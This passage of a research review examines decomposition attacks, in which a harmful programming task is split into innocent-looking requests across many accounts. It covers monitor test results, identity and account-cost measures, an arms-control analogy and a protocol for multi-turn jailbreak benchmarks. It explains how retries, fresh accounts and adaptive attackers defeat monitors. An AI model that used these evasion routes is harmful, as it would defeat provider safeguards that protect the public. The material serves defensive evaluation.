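If 1% of honest users never get an answer ($f = 1\%$), attack success stays at 80.2% however many attempts the provider allows. Counting users instead of requests seems to better reflect the harm that refusals do, although being refused sixteen times is certainly worse than being refused once. The formula for requests also assumes honest users are as persistent as attackers, but many would give up sooner.

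Retries help an attacker more when the monitor's decisions vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a task has four steps, and the monitor allows each request with an independent probability of 50%. An attacker succeeds about 6% of the time with one attempt per step, and 88% of the time with five. To stop a persistent attacker, the monitor must block at least one step every time. If it cannot tell attackers from honest users, it will also block that step for honest users.

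Refusals also give the attacker information. An attacker who gets an answer knows that the request worked, but a provider that blocks a request doesn't find out whether it stopped an attack or refused a legitimate customer. In the simulations, a program that learned only from whether its requests were allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with a median of 47.2% for an attacker that did not adapt.

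### Ten policies and 11,393 harmless requests

To test real monitors, Sun and colleagues generated 500 small programming tasks with harmful purposes and ran them only in an isolated test environment. They used nine to develop the method and screened the other 491, of which 262 qualified. A task qualified if commercial models refused it outright and a local model that does not refuse requests could not do it alone but could complete it by combining answers to separate requests.

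The experimenters then had language models rewrite each step as a request from an innocent setting, and kept a rewrite only if the answer to it passed the same software tests as the original step. The main dataset contains the 91 tasks with at least ten such rewrites for every step. When testing monitors, the experimenters repeatedly changed which of the equivalent requests counted as the attacker's without changing anything shown to the monitor, so a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising the style of the original attack.

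The ten policies were no defence, eight monitors that a provider could build, and an exact ledger of which step every request supplied. A provider could accept a policy only if it blocked no more than 1% of matched requests and no more than 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table gives results for one attempt per step. "Unseen tasks" come from 11 task families that were not used to build or tune the monitors.

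| Policy | Attack success, main test | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, unseen tasks | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model reading single requests | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Comparison with a list of known steps | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Exact ledger covering all accounts | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

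None of the ten policies stopped many attacks while staying within both limits. The running summary stopped attacks on unseen tasks very well, but it also blocked almost two-thirds of the harmless matched requests. In a further test on the unseen families, with about twelve harmless requests for every attack request, each policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed after one attempt and all of them after two. Attacks were easier to stop when there were fewer harmless requests. With one harmless request per attack request, the running summary held attack success to 40% after one attempt, though this rose to 84% after five.

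An easier check was meant to show that the test could detect a good defence. Within the limits, one monitor held average attack success to about 9% and another held it to zero, but a single retry raised both figures to about 99%.

Some monitors may have performed poorly partly because of how Sun and colleagues set them up. Four of them used a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. Almost every harmless rewrite began with more than 400 characters of background, so the text these monitors read seldom included the task itself. One of the four was adapted from the monitor that groups similar requests across accounts. It blocked nothing, but given the 400-character limit, this is weak evidence against the original design.

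The exact ledger avoids this problem because it recognises every step perfectly, but it still had to block more than a fifth of the matched requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests but stopped no attacks that used a new account for every step. A reference policy that knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack without blocking any harmless requests, and the difference between its results and the ledger's shows how much that knowledge helps.

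Whether a fifth is too much depends partly on the denominator. In one simulation, matched requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic. Blocking a quarter of them would affect about 0.016% of all harmless requests, which many providers would tolerate. Sun and colleagues object that adding unrelated traffic makes a defence look less disruptive without making it better at telling attackers from honest users. They are right, but a provider guarding against a catastrophe might still accept these refusals, which would fall mainly on programmers and security specialists.

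### Invented demand and unobserved pooling

The mathematics is sound under its assumptions, so the main uncertainty is how closely real services match them. How much must be sacrificed for protection depends on how many honest people want the least popular necessary step. In the experiment, that number reflects how many acceptable rewrites the language models produced, so it doesn't measure real demand. Sun and colleagues also dropped tasks with fewer than ten rewrites for any step. Protection would require less sacrifice for real tasks with a less popular necessary step.

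The attack success rates also exclude failures that the monitor did not cause. An attack counted as successful if the monitor allowed every necessary step, and the dataset contains only tasks known to work. The experimenters screened 491 tasks without a monitor and rejected 229 because some answer or the final assembly did not work. All the tasks were small pieces of software, so the results may not carry over to chemistry or fraud.

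Nobody outside the AI companies can check how often people pool answers from separate accounts, because public collections of conversations don't record it. The experimenters designed their attack requests to be indistinguishable from harmless ones, but real attackers may be less careful.

Some evidence suggests that accounts are easier to link than they appear. Pham and colleagues tried to match anonymous conversations to earlier ones by known authors, using only the text of the prompts. They correctly identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 users of coding agents, and for up to 10% of users of a general chatbot. Rewriting the prompts to hide the author's style made hardly any difference.

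A monitor could use such matches as clues, but they would be poor grounds for blocking anyone. At these settings, the method wrongly matched 10% of people who had no earlier conversations on record. The coding users were probably easier to identify because they had many conversations each, and a single correct match counted as success. Even a perfect method would connect only conversations by the same author, so it would find Ben if he made all the purchases himself in different hats, but not if he sent five friends. It would also expose people who had chosen anonymity for innocent reasons.

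### Identity checks in 2026

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs evidence from outside the traffic, or some control over what people can combine. AI companies adopted several such measures in 2026, often also to prevent account theft or other misuse. The companies describe what the measures require of users, but give no figures for how many split tasks the measures stop.

Verifying users' identities can join several linkable groups into one. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing checks for "a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities. Users show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal.

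OpenAI goes further for cybersecurity. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals seeking trusted access must pass a government ID check. According to OpenAI, they also need a paid plan and a physical security key, which existing users had to have by October 1, 2026.

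These programmes cover only sensitive capabilities, while a decomposition attack consists of requests that look permissible. The programmes can still stop a split task if one necessary step requires passing the check. This works best if the provider reviews all of a person's verified accounts together, but it doesn't reveal verified people who are working together.

Checks also create errors. OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected individual users and invited them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval.

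### Raising the cost of a new account

If a provider can't identify its users, it can try to make extra accounts expensive. Requiring verification by text message adds little to the cost. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that the average price of a fake phone verification in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. These figures cover social media and commercial platforms in general, so prices for AI services may differ.

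In the test by Sun and colleagues on unseen tasks, the attacker needed at most about 5.4 accounts per task on average, even with up to five attempts at each step. At those prices, phone checks would cost the attacker about $1.40 per task in the United States and $27 in Japan. Neither sum would deter someone planning a serious crime, and a fee large enough to do so would also drive away honest newcomers.

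Banning accounts hinders fraudsters only if replacements are hard to get. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost. In response to such networks, the company strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Kirk, who works for Okta, recommends passkeys, which are logins that are hard to share or create in bulk. Okta had not yet seen passkeys in the sign-up fraud it tracks, but that may change if more services require them. Okta also sells identity products, so it has an interest in the recommendation.

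*STAR* (2026) describes a system that caps how often each registered user can gain access in a given period, without revealing to the service which requests came from the same person. Somebody who registers $N$ times under a cap of $K$ gets at most $K \times N$ uses in that period, so the protection depends partly on how hard it is to register more than once. The cap limits retries, but a cap high enough for ordinary work easily allows a task with four steps.

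### Permission for a particular job

A provider can also limit permission to a particular purpose. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for the company's trusted-access programme applies only to a particular person or service, project, model and product. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test.

Such limits are easiest to enforce when an AI agent acts on a computer system. OpenAI tells developers to compare each sensitive action with the approved scope before the agent carries it out, and to stop if no review is available. This can work even when the requests come from unlinked accounts, because every action needs permission from the owner of the system it affects. But OpenAI leaves developers to set up these controls, and the controls don't cover advice that a user copies into another program.

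Many people reach a model through another company's product, so the provider may see only that company's account. OpenAI lets developers tag each request with a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user. If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity work, it can then suspend that user instead of the whole company. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but does not require them. For visitors who haven't logged in, a developer may send a code for the session instead, so a person who returns later would look like a new user.

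### Keeping the raw answers back

Attackers can't combine a model's answers if they never receive them. Anthropic applies this idea to companies that use Claude's less restricted cybersecurity functions on behalf of customers. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, staff at these companies operate the model, and customers receive only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. Customers never write prompts or see the model's raw output. In October 2026, Anthropic was accepting applications for such services but not yet for products that customers could operate themselves.

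This limits which pieces a customer can collect, though a finished report may still be one of them. The company's staff also see everything. It doesn't suit an ordinary chatbot well, because users want to read the answers and use them as they please.

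## How far does the comparison with arms control hold?

Arms inspectors and AI providers both have to notice when somebody puts together a prohibited result from permitted pieces. Providers can learn from how inspectors organise that work, but most of the arithmetic of nuclear accounting doesn't apply to AI, because the steps of a split task usually aren't interchangeable the way kilograms of plutonium are.

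| Arms control | AI service | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material balance | Conversation record | Partial | Both bring many small steps together, but a conversation has no expected total |
| Inspected site | Account | Partial | Both have a responsible holder, but a user can replace an account in minutes |
| Undeclared site | Another account or provider | Close | Perfect records of one place contain nothing about the other |
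| Significant quantity | Completed capability | Poor | Any 8 kg of plutonium will do, but a capability needs particular pieces |
| Inspector | Monitor | Partial | Both look for signs of a violation, but an inspector mostly measures and a monitor interprets |

### Additive and complementary harm

Harm is additive if every piece brings the result closer by its own amount, whatever else the person has. It is complementary if the pieces work only together. Let $m_i$ be the amount taken at step $i$ and $Q$ the amount needed. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the attacker has piece $i$ and 0 otherwise. The task is complete when

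$$m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n \ge Q \quad \text{(additive)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n = 1 \quad \text{(complementary)}.$$

A diverter who has 6 kg of plutonium and loses access to one plant can take the 2 kg still needed from another plant. In the second formula, the product is zero if any factor is zero.

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a general version of this for AI agents. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability alone may reach it together if it requires something from both. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that computer-security researchers have studied similar combinations for decades. The paper also examines 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks for AI systems that use tools. In 42.6% of them, some step needed several earlier results at once, as booking a flight might need both a price and a visa check. These were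 ordinary tasks, so the figure is weak evidence about harmful ones. But a task whose steps run one after another also fails if one step is missing, so complementary steps are probably more common than 42.6% suggests.

### Four customers with the same total

Suppose a birthday party needs flour, candles and cups, and fails without any one of them. Honest villagers buy all three, so a monitor gives each purchase the same low suspicion score of 0.2. Four customers make three purchases each:

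| Customer | Purchases | Sum of scores | Pieces of a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Flour, flour, flour | 0.6 | 1 of 3 |
| Churchwarden | Candles, candles, candles | 0.6 | 1 of 3 |
| Football club | Cups, cups, cups | 0.6 | 1 of 3 |
| Ben | Flour, candles, cups | 0.6 | 3 of 3 |

A single purchase can't identify Ben, because flour, candles and cups each make up a third of his purchases and a third of the honest customers'. A bookkeeper who goes by the total score has to flag all four tabs or none, so recall and the false-positive rate are either both 100% or both zero. A bookkeeper who reads the three purchases on each tab together can pick out Ben.

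The total is also a poor guide to what a refusal achieves. If the shopkeeper won't sell Ben candles, Ben's total falls only from 0.6 to 0.4, even though he can no longer hold the party.

Reading the purchases together shows that a buyer can hold a party, but not whom it is for. A neighbour who buys flour, candles and cups for her son's birthday also has all three pieces. To tell her from Ben, the bookkeeper would need something more, such as the name on the cake.

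The example assumes that the monitor scores each purchase alone. If it scored each one based on the earlier purchases as well, it could give Ben's third purchase 0.9, but it would then already be assessing the purchases together.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) report a rough experimental parallel in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They generated harmful conversations and harmless counterparts on matching topics, all with eight user messages so that length could not distinguish them. One monitor took a weighted sum of three warning signs: drift from the original subject, accumulation of sensitive details, and the model's growing willingness to comply. Its AUC was about 0.60, not much better than guessing. Language models that read the whole transcript had AUCs close to 1.

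The parallel is loose because the sum combined three different signals instead of one suspicion score per message. The synthetic conversations may also have been easy for the models that read them. On attacks written by people, the AUC of one of these models, Llama Guard 3, fell to 0.695, though another, Qwen3Guard, still reached 0.997.

The count of accumulated details could mislead because it relied partly on software that picks out the names of people and places. A harmless conversation about Marie Curie could therefore score higher than one in which the user was piecing together facts about a fictional target.

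### When a running total is enough

A running total works when the pieces are interchangeable and the harm depends on how many someone collects. The monitor also has to know how many an honest user would collect.

AI services do have some problems of this kind. For the companies that used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, losing any hundred answers would hardly have mattered. A provider can count such requests, as well as how often a user tries again after a refusal. The lesson of the yearly material balance applies quite directly to these cases: a limit on the long-run total is harder to evade by spreading requests out than a daily limit.

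When the pieces differ and the result needs all of them, the provider needs a record of which pieces, or capabilities, each user has obtained. The checklist in *Magnet* is a simple example. With Spera's framework, a provider that has rules about which capabilities together produce which others could work out the smallest forbidden combinations in advance and compare each user's record with them.

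Someone has to supply the rules, however, and Pramod and colleagues think the full set of harmful goals can't be known in advance. Nuclear inspectors maintain a much shorter list. After the IAEA's Board considered two more elements, neptunium and americium, in 1999, the agency wrote to 39 states for information.

A total can still serve as a first check that takes little compute. The monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues uses one to decide which groups of requests a language model should read together. This works if the pieces look at least slightly suspicious. If they are as ordinary as flour, the total would send either everybody's requests for review or nobody's.

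Building a bomb is also a complementary task, since plutonium is useless for the purpose without a working design and the other parts. Inspectors can still rely heavily on a running total of one component, the nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that getting this material is the hardest step, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation.

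If tracking any single piece is not enough, as when a state buys ordinary equipment from many suppliers, the IAEA's analysis of possible routes to a weapon is a better model for monitoring split tasks than its material balance accounting.

### Measurement and meaning

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles distinguished a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. The inspectors measured the neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification depends on such physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. Their paper concerns military systems, but the point applies at least as strongly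 to a monitor that has to judge what a conversation means.

Averaging a model's repeated judgements doesn't remove an error they share, just as averaging repeated measurements from a faulty scale doesn't remove the scale's error. If a model gets the chemistry wrong, all its scores for a conversation will probably reflect the same mistake. An operator can test a scale with a known weight, but there is no equivalent standard for testing judgements of malice.

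A nuclear plant's operator also tells inspectors how much material should be there. Ordinary chatbot users make no such declaration, so a monitor has no stated amount or purpose to check their requests against. OpenAI's approvals for particular cybersecurity projects come closest to a declaration, but they cover only a small part of what people do with a model.

In another respect the provider knows more than the inspector, because it can keep an exact copy of everything the model has released. The nuclear inspector knows what plutonium can do but is unsure how much has left the plant, and better measurement can reduce that uncertainty. The provider is unsure what the released text is for, which better measurement does not help to establish.

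### A few states and millions of accounts

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, a little more than two per location. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), it carried out nearly 3,000 in 2025, in a system covering 191 states. If a provider with 10 million accounts made 3,000 human reviews a year, it would reach about one account in 3,300.

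A threshold that is reasonable for material balances could also be unusable for a chatbot, because the same error rate would apply to far more cases. If inspectors made one decision a year about each of 191 states and raised a false alarm 5% of the time, they would have about ten false alarms to investigate. A provider doing the same for 10 million accounts would have 500,000. On the other hand, the provider can learn what ordinary use looks like from millions of honest users, whereas inspectors have few states to compare, each with a different nuclear industry.

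Inspectors also know whom they are dealing with. An article in Just Security similarly argues that American export controls were designed for separate transfers between known parties, so they fit poorly with a model that produces unlimited answers for users who may be anonymous.

### Consent and recovery

Inspectors need a state's cooperation to enter its facilities. In a July 2025 letter, the IAEA reminded Iran that verification of its declared stock of highly enriched uranium was overdue under the agency's one-month goal (IAEA, 2025). Almost a year later, inspectors still had no access to the facilities affected by the June 2025 war (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026).

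An AI provider has more control within its own service than arms inspectors have within a state. It writes the terms that users accept, conversations pass through its servers, and it can block an answer or close an account without asking a board of governments. Outside that service, it can't inspect a user's home or stop the user from switching to another provider. A user can also open a new account under another name, while a state can't avoid inspectors by changing its identity.

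Providers have more reason than inspectors to act before a step is complete. Inspectors may find missing plutonium and return it to safeguards, as the operator at Tokai did with the powder stuck to its equipment. The IAEA can also stop tracking material that a plant has used up or diluted beyond practical recovery. A provider cannot take back an answer that someone has read, and the reader can copy it for others. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* points out that even a provider that checks answers as the model writes them must either hold the text back, which makes every user wait, or send it piece by piece, in which case blocking the rest cannot take back the beginning.

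Late detection still has some value if the attacker lacks a piece, because the provider can withhold it. This is a reason to keep old entries in a record of capabilities, even though they cause false alarms. Someone who obtained a piece three years ago may well still have it.

### The case for and against the comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The works cover four areas: the early history of the technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Monitoring users' conversations is not one of them. Researchers who study split tasks tend to look for precedents outside the nuclear field. Sun and colleagues turn to computer security, including work on attackers who imitate normal traffic or create many false identities. Mishra and colleagues cite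 research on privacy, where harmless facts about a person can become sensitive when combined.

The ratings in the table, the example of the four customers and the conditions for using a running total are therefore inferences from the evidence on each side, not conclusions that Hatz, Baker or the other authors reached.

The best argument for the comparison is how inspectors improved after their failure in Iraq. They began looking beyond declared sites and using outside information, including tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker finds that the strongest verification systems had no known major failures by 2023, though there had been few known attempts at serious violations, and undetected ones would not be counted. The shift toward outside information is still a useful example for AI providers, which also need outside evidence when they cannot link accounts.

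Another lesson from arms control is to guard the hardest step instead of every step. Ideally, the step a provider guards would also be the indispensable one that the fewest honest users want. Baker adds that the strongest verification systems all followed weaker ones, which supports starting with incomplete safeguards. However, Baker is writing about treaties on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, as they can plutonium.

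The opposing case is that information has no hardest step that anyone can guard for long. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they withhold plutonium, because people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, add that when a capable model runs on a user's own hardware, nobody can detect misuse or enforce safeguards. They consider nuclear-style verification no longer sufficient and propose instead to tax developers according to the risks their models create.

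Hatz replies to critics that the analogy doesn't have to supply a template, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. The poor match between a significant quantity and a completed capability is one such lesson. This reply answers the objection that the two fields are too different to compare, but not the practical objection about local models. Withholding a step protects people only while the guarded model does that step better than any unguarded model the attacker can run. The small unguarded model in DecompBench could not do the whole tasks alone, but as publicly downloadable models improve, providers will have fewer steps left worth guarding.

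## How should multi-turn jailbreak tests be designed?

A test can compare what an attacker achieves with and without the guarded model. Many multi-turn tests leave this comparison out. Some also leave out honest users, so a monitor that blocked every user would get a perfect score.

### A protocol in eight parts

The evidence on message filters, conversation monitors and linked accounts suggests eight rules for testers:

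1. Set the false-positive limit before seeing any results, and choose the monitor's threshold on separate data. Otherwise a tester can pick whichever threshold flatters the monitor. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues reported it as a failure when a monitor went over the limit in the final test, and did not adjust its threshold.
2. State the unit of review for every figure, since rates per message and per conversation aren't comparable, and a good recall for single accounts does not carry over to an attacker who uses five.
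3. Include matched benign requests, and report their false-positive rate separately, so that a mass of unrelated requests can't hide how often the monitor blocks people whose work resembles an attack.
4. Split the same tasks more and less finely, and report the worst result as well as the average. An attacker can choose the split that works best.
5. Record when each alarm comes, for example by using the harm window, since a late alarm prevents nothing.
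6. Let the attacker retry and open new accounts, since in Sun and colleagues' tests a single retry undid defences that had looked nearly perfect. Count the requests, accounts, time and money that each attack uses, so that readers can judge who could afford it.
7. Count an attack as successful only if it completes the whole task. Report refusals separately from the agent's own mistakes, because developers are trying to eliminate the mistakes.
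8. Give the tasks to a weaker, unguarded model by itself, both whole and in steps. If it succeeds, the guarded model added little.

### Why the number of steps has to vary

Studies disagree about whether finer splitting helps the attacker. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 harmful tasks for AI agents, each spread over two to seven messages in one conversation. Across six models, spreading the task out raised attack success by an average of 16 percentage points compared with giving the agent the whole task at once, with increases ranging from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

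Li and colleagues then lengthened the conversations for 70 of the tasks to between five and ten messages. Attack success rose when a language model split the tasks more finely. It also rose, though to a lower level, when they only inserted unrelated requests between the original ones. Length therefore seems to matter by itself, so a test that compares three steps with ten should include a three-step version padded to ten messages.

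*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) also found that accuracy improved as a weak model broke questions into more parts for GPT-4.1. But when the stronger model was willing to answer the original question, splitting it made the final answer worse. The attacker's gain evidently came from the stronger model's help rather than from the splitting itself.

In DecompBench, by contrast, Kothamasu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the number of steps and attack success. Each task is split in only one way, so the three-step and nine-step results come from different tasks, and the nine-step tasks may be harder. To isolate the effect of splitting, a tester has to split the same task in several ways.

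The worst case is probably an attack with an intermediate number of steps. Smaller steps are easier to carry out and less suspicious, but using more of them creates more chances to fail. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $q$, the whole attack succeeds with probability $q^n$. For example, three large steps that each succeed 70% of the time give an overall success rate of 34%. Six smaller steps at 92% give 61%, and twelve even smaller steps at 93% give 42%.

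### A specimen report

Suppose a tester evaluates a monitor that reviews one account at a time. The tester decides beforehand that the monitor may flag at most 1% of honest accounts that make matched benign requests. The tester then tries each of 100 harmful tasks whole and split into three, six and twelve steps. The attacker may retry each step twice. The test has two versions, one in which all requests come from the same account and one in which each request comes from a new account.

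The specimen uses invented numbers:

| Attack success (invented) | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 1% | 6% | 8% | 5% |
| New account for every request | 3% | 34% | 61% | 42% |

An attacker who uses six steps and six or more accounts succeeds 60% of the time, but the average across the eight cells is 20%, so the provider could truthfully announce that its safeguards stopped 80% of attacks. A tester who tried only one account would have found an average success rate of 5% and a worst result of 8%. A tester who used new accounts but tried only the finest split would also have missed the cell where the safeguards were weakest.

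The report should also describe what happened to the 100 tasks in that cell:

| Outcome with six steps and new accounts (invented) | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Alarm in time to stop the task | 30 |
| Alarm only after the task was complete | 12 |
| Task completed without an alarm | 49 |
| Task failed without an alarm | 9 |

Recall is 42%, but only 30% of the attacks set off an alarm in time. The nine attacks that failed without an alarm don't count as successes for the monitor. If the weaker model alone completes two of the tasks when given them whole and five when given them in six steps, the guarded model adds 56 percentage points to the success rate the attacker could have reached without it.

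### What 29 detections in 29 trials prove

Brown and colleagues reported that their monitor caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task inside one conversation. If the monitor's true miss rate is $m$ and the trials are independent, the chance of 29 detections in a row is $(1-m)^{29}$. The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^{29} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/29} \approx 0.098$$

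A monitor that misses almost one attack in ten would therefore still catch every attack in one out of twenty such tests. After $n$ trials without a miss, the limit is roughly $3/n$. Getting it below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss. A single miss among the 29 trials would have raised the limit from about 10% to about 15%.

The trials were probably not independent, since only six people did all the testing and each may have kept to a favourite approach. In the extreme case, where each person's sessions would all succeed or all fail, there were at most six independent trials, and the limit rises to 39%.

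Sun and colleagues guard against this problem by grouping related tasks into families and treating each family as an independent unit. Their final test has 23 tasks in 11 families. They average results within each family before combining families, so that a family with many similar tasks doesn't dominate the result. Running the same tasks again in a different order adds no independent evidence about new tasks.

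Dividing a test's tasks into groups makes the estimate for each group less precise. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li and colleagues put the attack success rate on all of MT-AgentRisk at 72.1%, with a standard error of 2.3 points. For the 30% of tasks that they split into subtasks, the rate was 69.4%, with a standard error of 4.3 points. For the remaining tasks, which conceal a harmful instruction in other ways, it was 73.2%. The 3.8-point gap between the two groups is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points, so the test can't show which kind of attack works better.

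Reporting the worst cell may also overstate the attack success rate, because chance may have raised that cell's result. If all eight cells in the specimen had a true rate of 20%, and their errors were independent, the highest result would still be about 26% on average. The specimen's 61% is far too high for chance alone to explain, though with 100 tasks the true rate could be from about 51% to 70%. A tester should repeat the worst cell with new tasks and publish both results.

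### How current benchmarks compare

Many familiar safety tests are single-turn. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents a multi-turn test for agents, lists HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench among those that are neither multi-turn nor agentic. Leaving out multi-turn tests affects which models look safest. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the security vendor Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that testing leading closed models with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks gave a different ranking from either kind of test alone.

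The benchmark *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,053 conversations of three to ten turns in English and Chinese. Human annotators wrote the user's side, and one of three language models played the assistant. Another language model scored the tested model's answers from 1 to 10. Each conversation received the lowest score of any of its turns, and a score below seven counted as a successful attack. The highest attack success rate was 69.6%, for Baichuan2-7B-Chat.

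Scoring a conversation by its lowest-scoring turn is sensible, because one bad answer can be enough to cause harm. But it makes long conversations look more dangerous, because every extra turn is another chance of a low score. Cao and colleagues also looked at individual turns for one type of attack and found that safety deteriorated after the fourth, which is better evidence that the later turns were harder.

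Every model in SafeDialBench receives the same prewritten conversation history. This makes the models easy to compare, but the user's messages can't adapt to a model's answers, and a model that would have refused at turn two has to continue as if it hadn't. *Helpful to a Fault* describes STING, an automated tester that adapts its follow-up requests and records which phases of an illegal task the agent has completed. Agents completed substantially more with STING than with single prompts or earlier multi-turn methods designed for chatbots.

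STING also measures the time to the first jailbreak. Two models can have the same 60% attack success rate in ten-turn attempts, but if one is usually jailbroken at turn two and the other at turn nine, a monitor has much longer to notice the attack on the second.

MT-AgentRisk uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether an agent completed each task, but many of its tasks don't need splitting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 45% of the tasks when it received them whole. Li and colleagues used the benchmark to test a defence that gives agents safety lessons learned from practice runs. With these lessons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of 170 harmless tasks. This is encouraging, but the harmless tasks were general, and even for similar tasks the true refusal rate could be as high as 1.7%.

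*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, pairing each harmful conversation in MT-AgentRisk with a harmless one that involves the same tools. It reports how many attacks its defence catches and what happens to harmless conversations with and without the defence. However, it counts an attack as successful whenever the agent's final response is not a refusal. By a similar measure, Qwen3-Coder-30B would have succeeded on about 98% of the split tasks in DecompBench, but it completed 32%.

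The table compares the main tests. The Oxford benchmark is by Pramod and colleagues, the Johns Hopkins benchmark is by Sun and colleagues, and the distributed-attack test is by Brown and colleagues.

| Test | Harmless cases | Same task split several ways | Alarm timing | Retries | Completion checked | Weaker model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench | None | No | No | No | No | No |
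| MT-AgentRisk | General tasks | For 70 tasks | No | No | Yes | No |
| DecompBench | None | Whole and one split | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oxford benchmark | Multi-step controls, 10% limit | No | Harm window | No | Fixed transcripts | No |
| Johns Hopkins benchmark | Matched requests, 1% limit | No | Decision before each answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distributed-attack test | Mostly unrelated traffic | No | Steps before alarm | By human testers | Separately from detection | Yes |

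The Johns Hopkins benchmark meets the most items, but it splits each task in only one way. None of the six fills in a grid like the one in the specimen.

### What institutes and AI companies report

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a general method that gets a model to help with a harmful process over many interactions. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months, although the testers eventually broke every system. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's December 2025 announcement of the institute's trends report, also says that every system tested remained vulnerable.

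Expert time is a useful measure because it includes retries and adaptation, which prewritten conversations leave out. But it depends on the experts' skill and doesn't measure how many honest users a safeguard blocks. Like the attempts to break Anthropic's classifiers, it may also reveal little about decomposition.

AI companies now publish multi-turn results alongside single-turn ones. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Reporting these three results separately is good practice because an overall score would have hidden the weaker single-turn result.

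Multi-turn tests should also report results for each type of harm, because an average can hide a serious weakness in one of them. According to Section 8 of an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model gave appropriate responses 94% of the time in multi-turn tests about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. This was the largest improvement in ten risk categories. If Opus 4.6 had scored 95% in the other nine, its average would still have been 92%. The summary connects the improvement with updated graders, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from the model.

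Changing the test causes a similar difficulty. Anthropic updated part of its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats. A test that never changes goes out of date, but scores from two versions of a test aren't comparable unless the company also runs the older model on the new version.

### Cost, ordinary risk and publication

A full grid takes a long time to run. Kothamasu and colleagues needed about 36 hours to test one model on their 253 split tasks, because the simulated company could handle only one task at a time. At that speed, 300 trials in each of eight cells would take about two weeks. Human testing takes even longer. Brown and colleagues' six testers worked for two months.

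A tester can save most of this effort by starting with 30 trials per cell and then running 300 new ones in the cell that looks worst. That takes just over three days. The first round may pick the wrong cell, but usually only when two cells are almost equally bad, so the mistake matters little. AISI has released a tool based on a similar idea, called optstop, which continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. The tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good will overstate safety.

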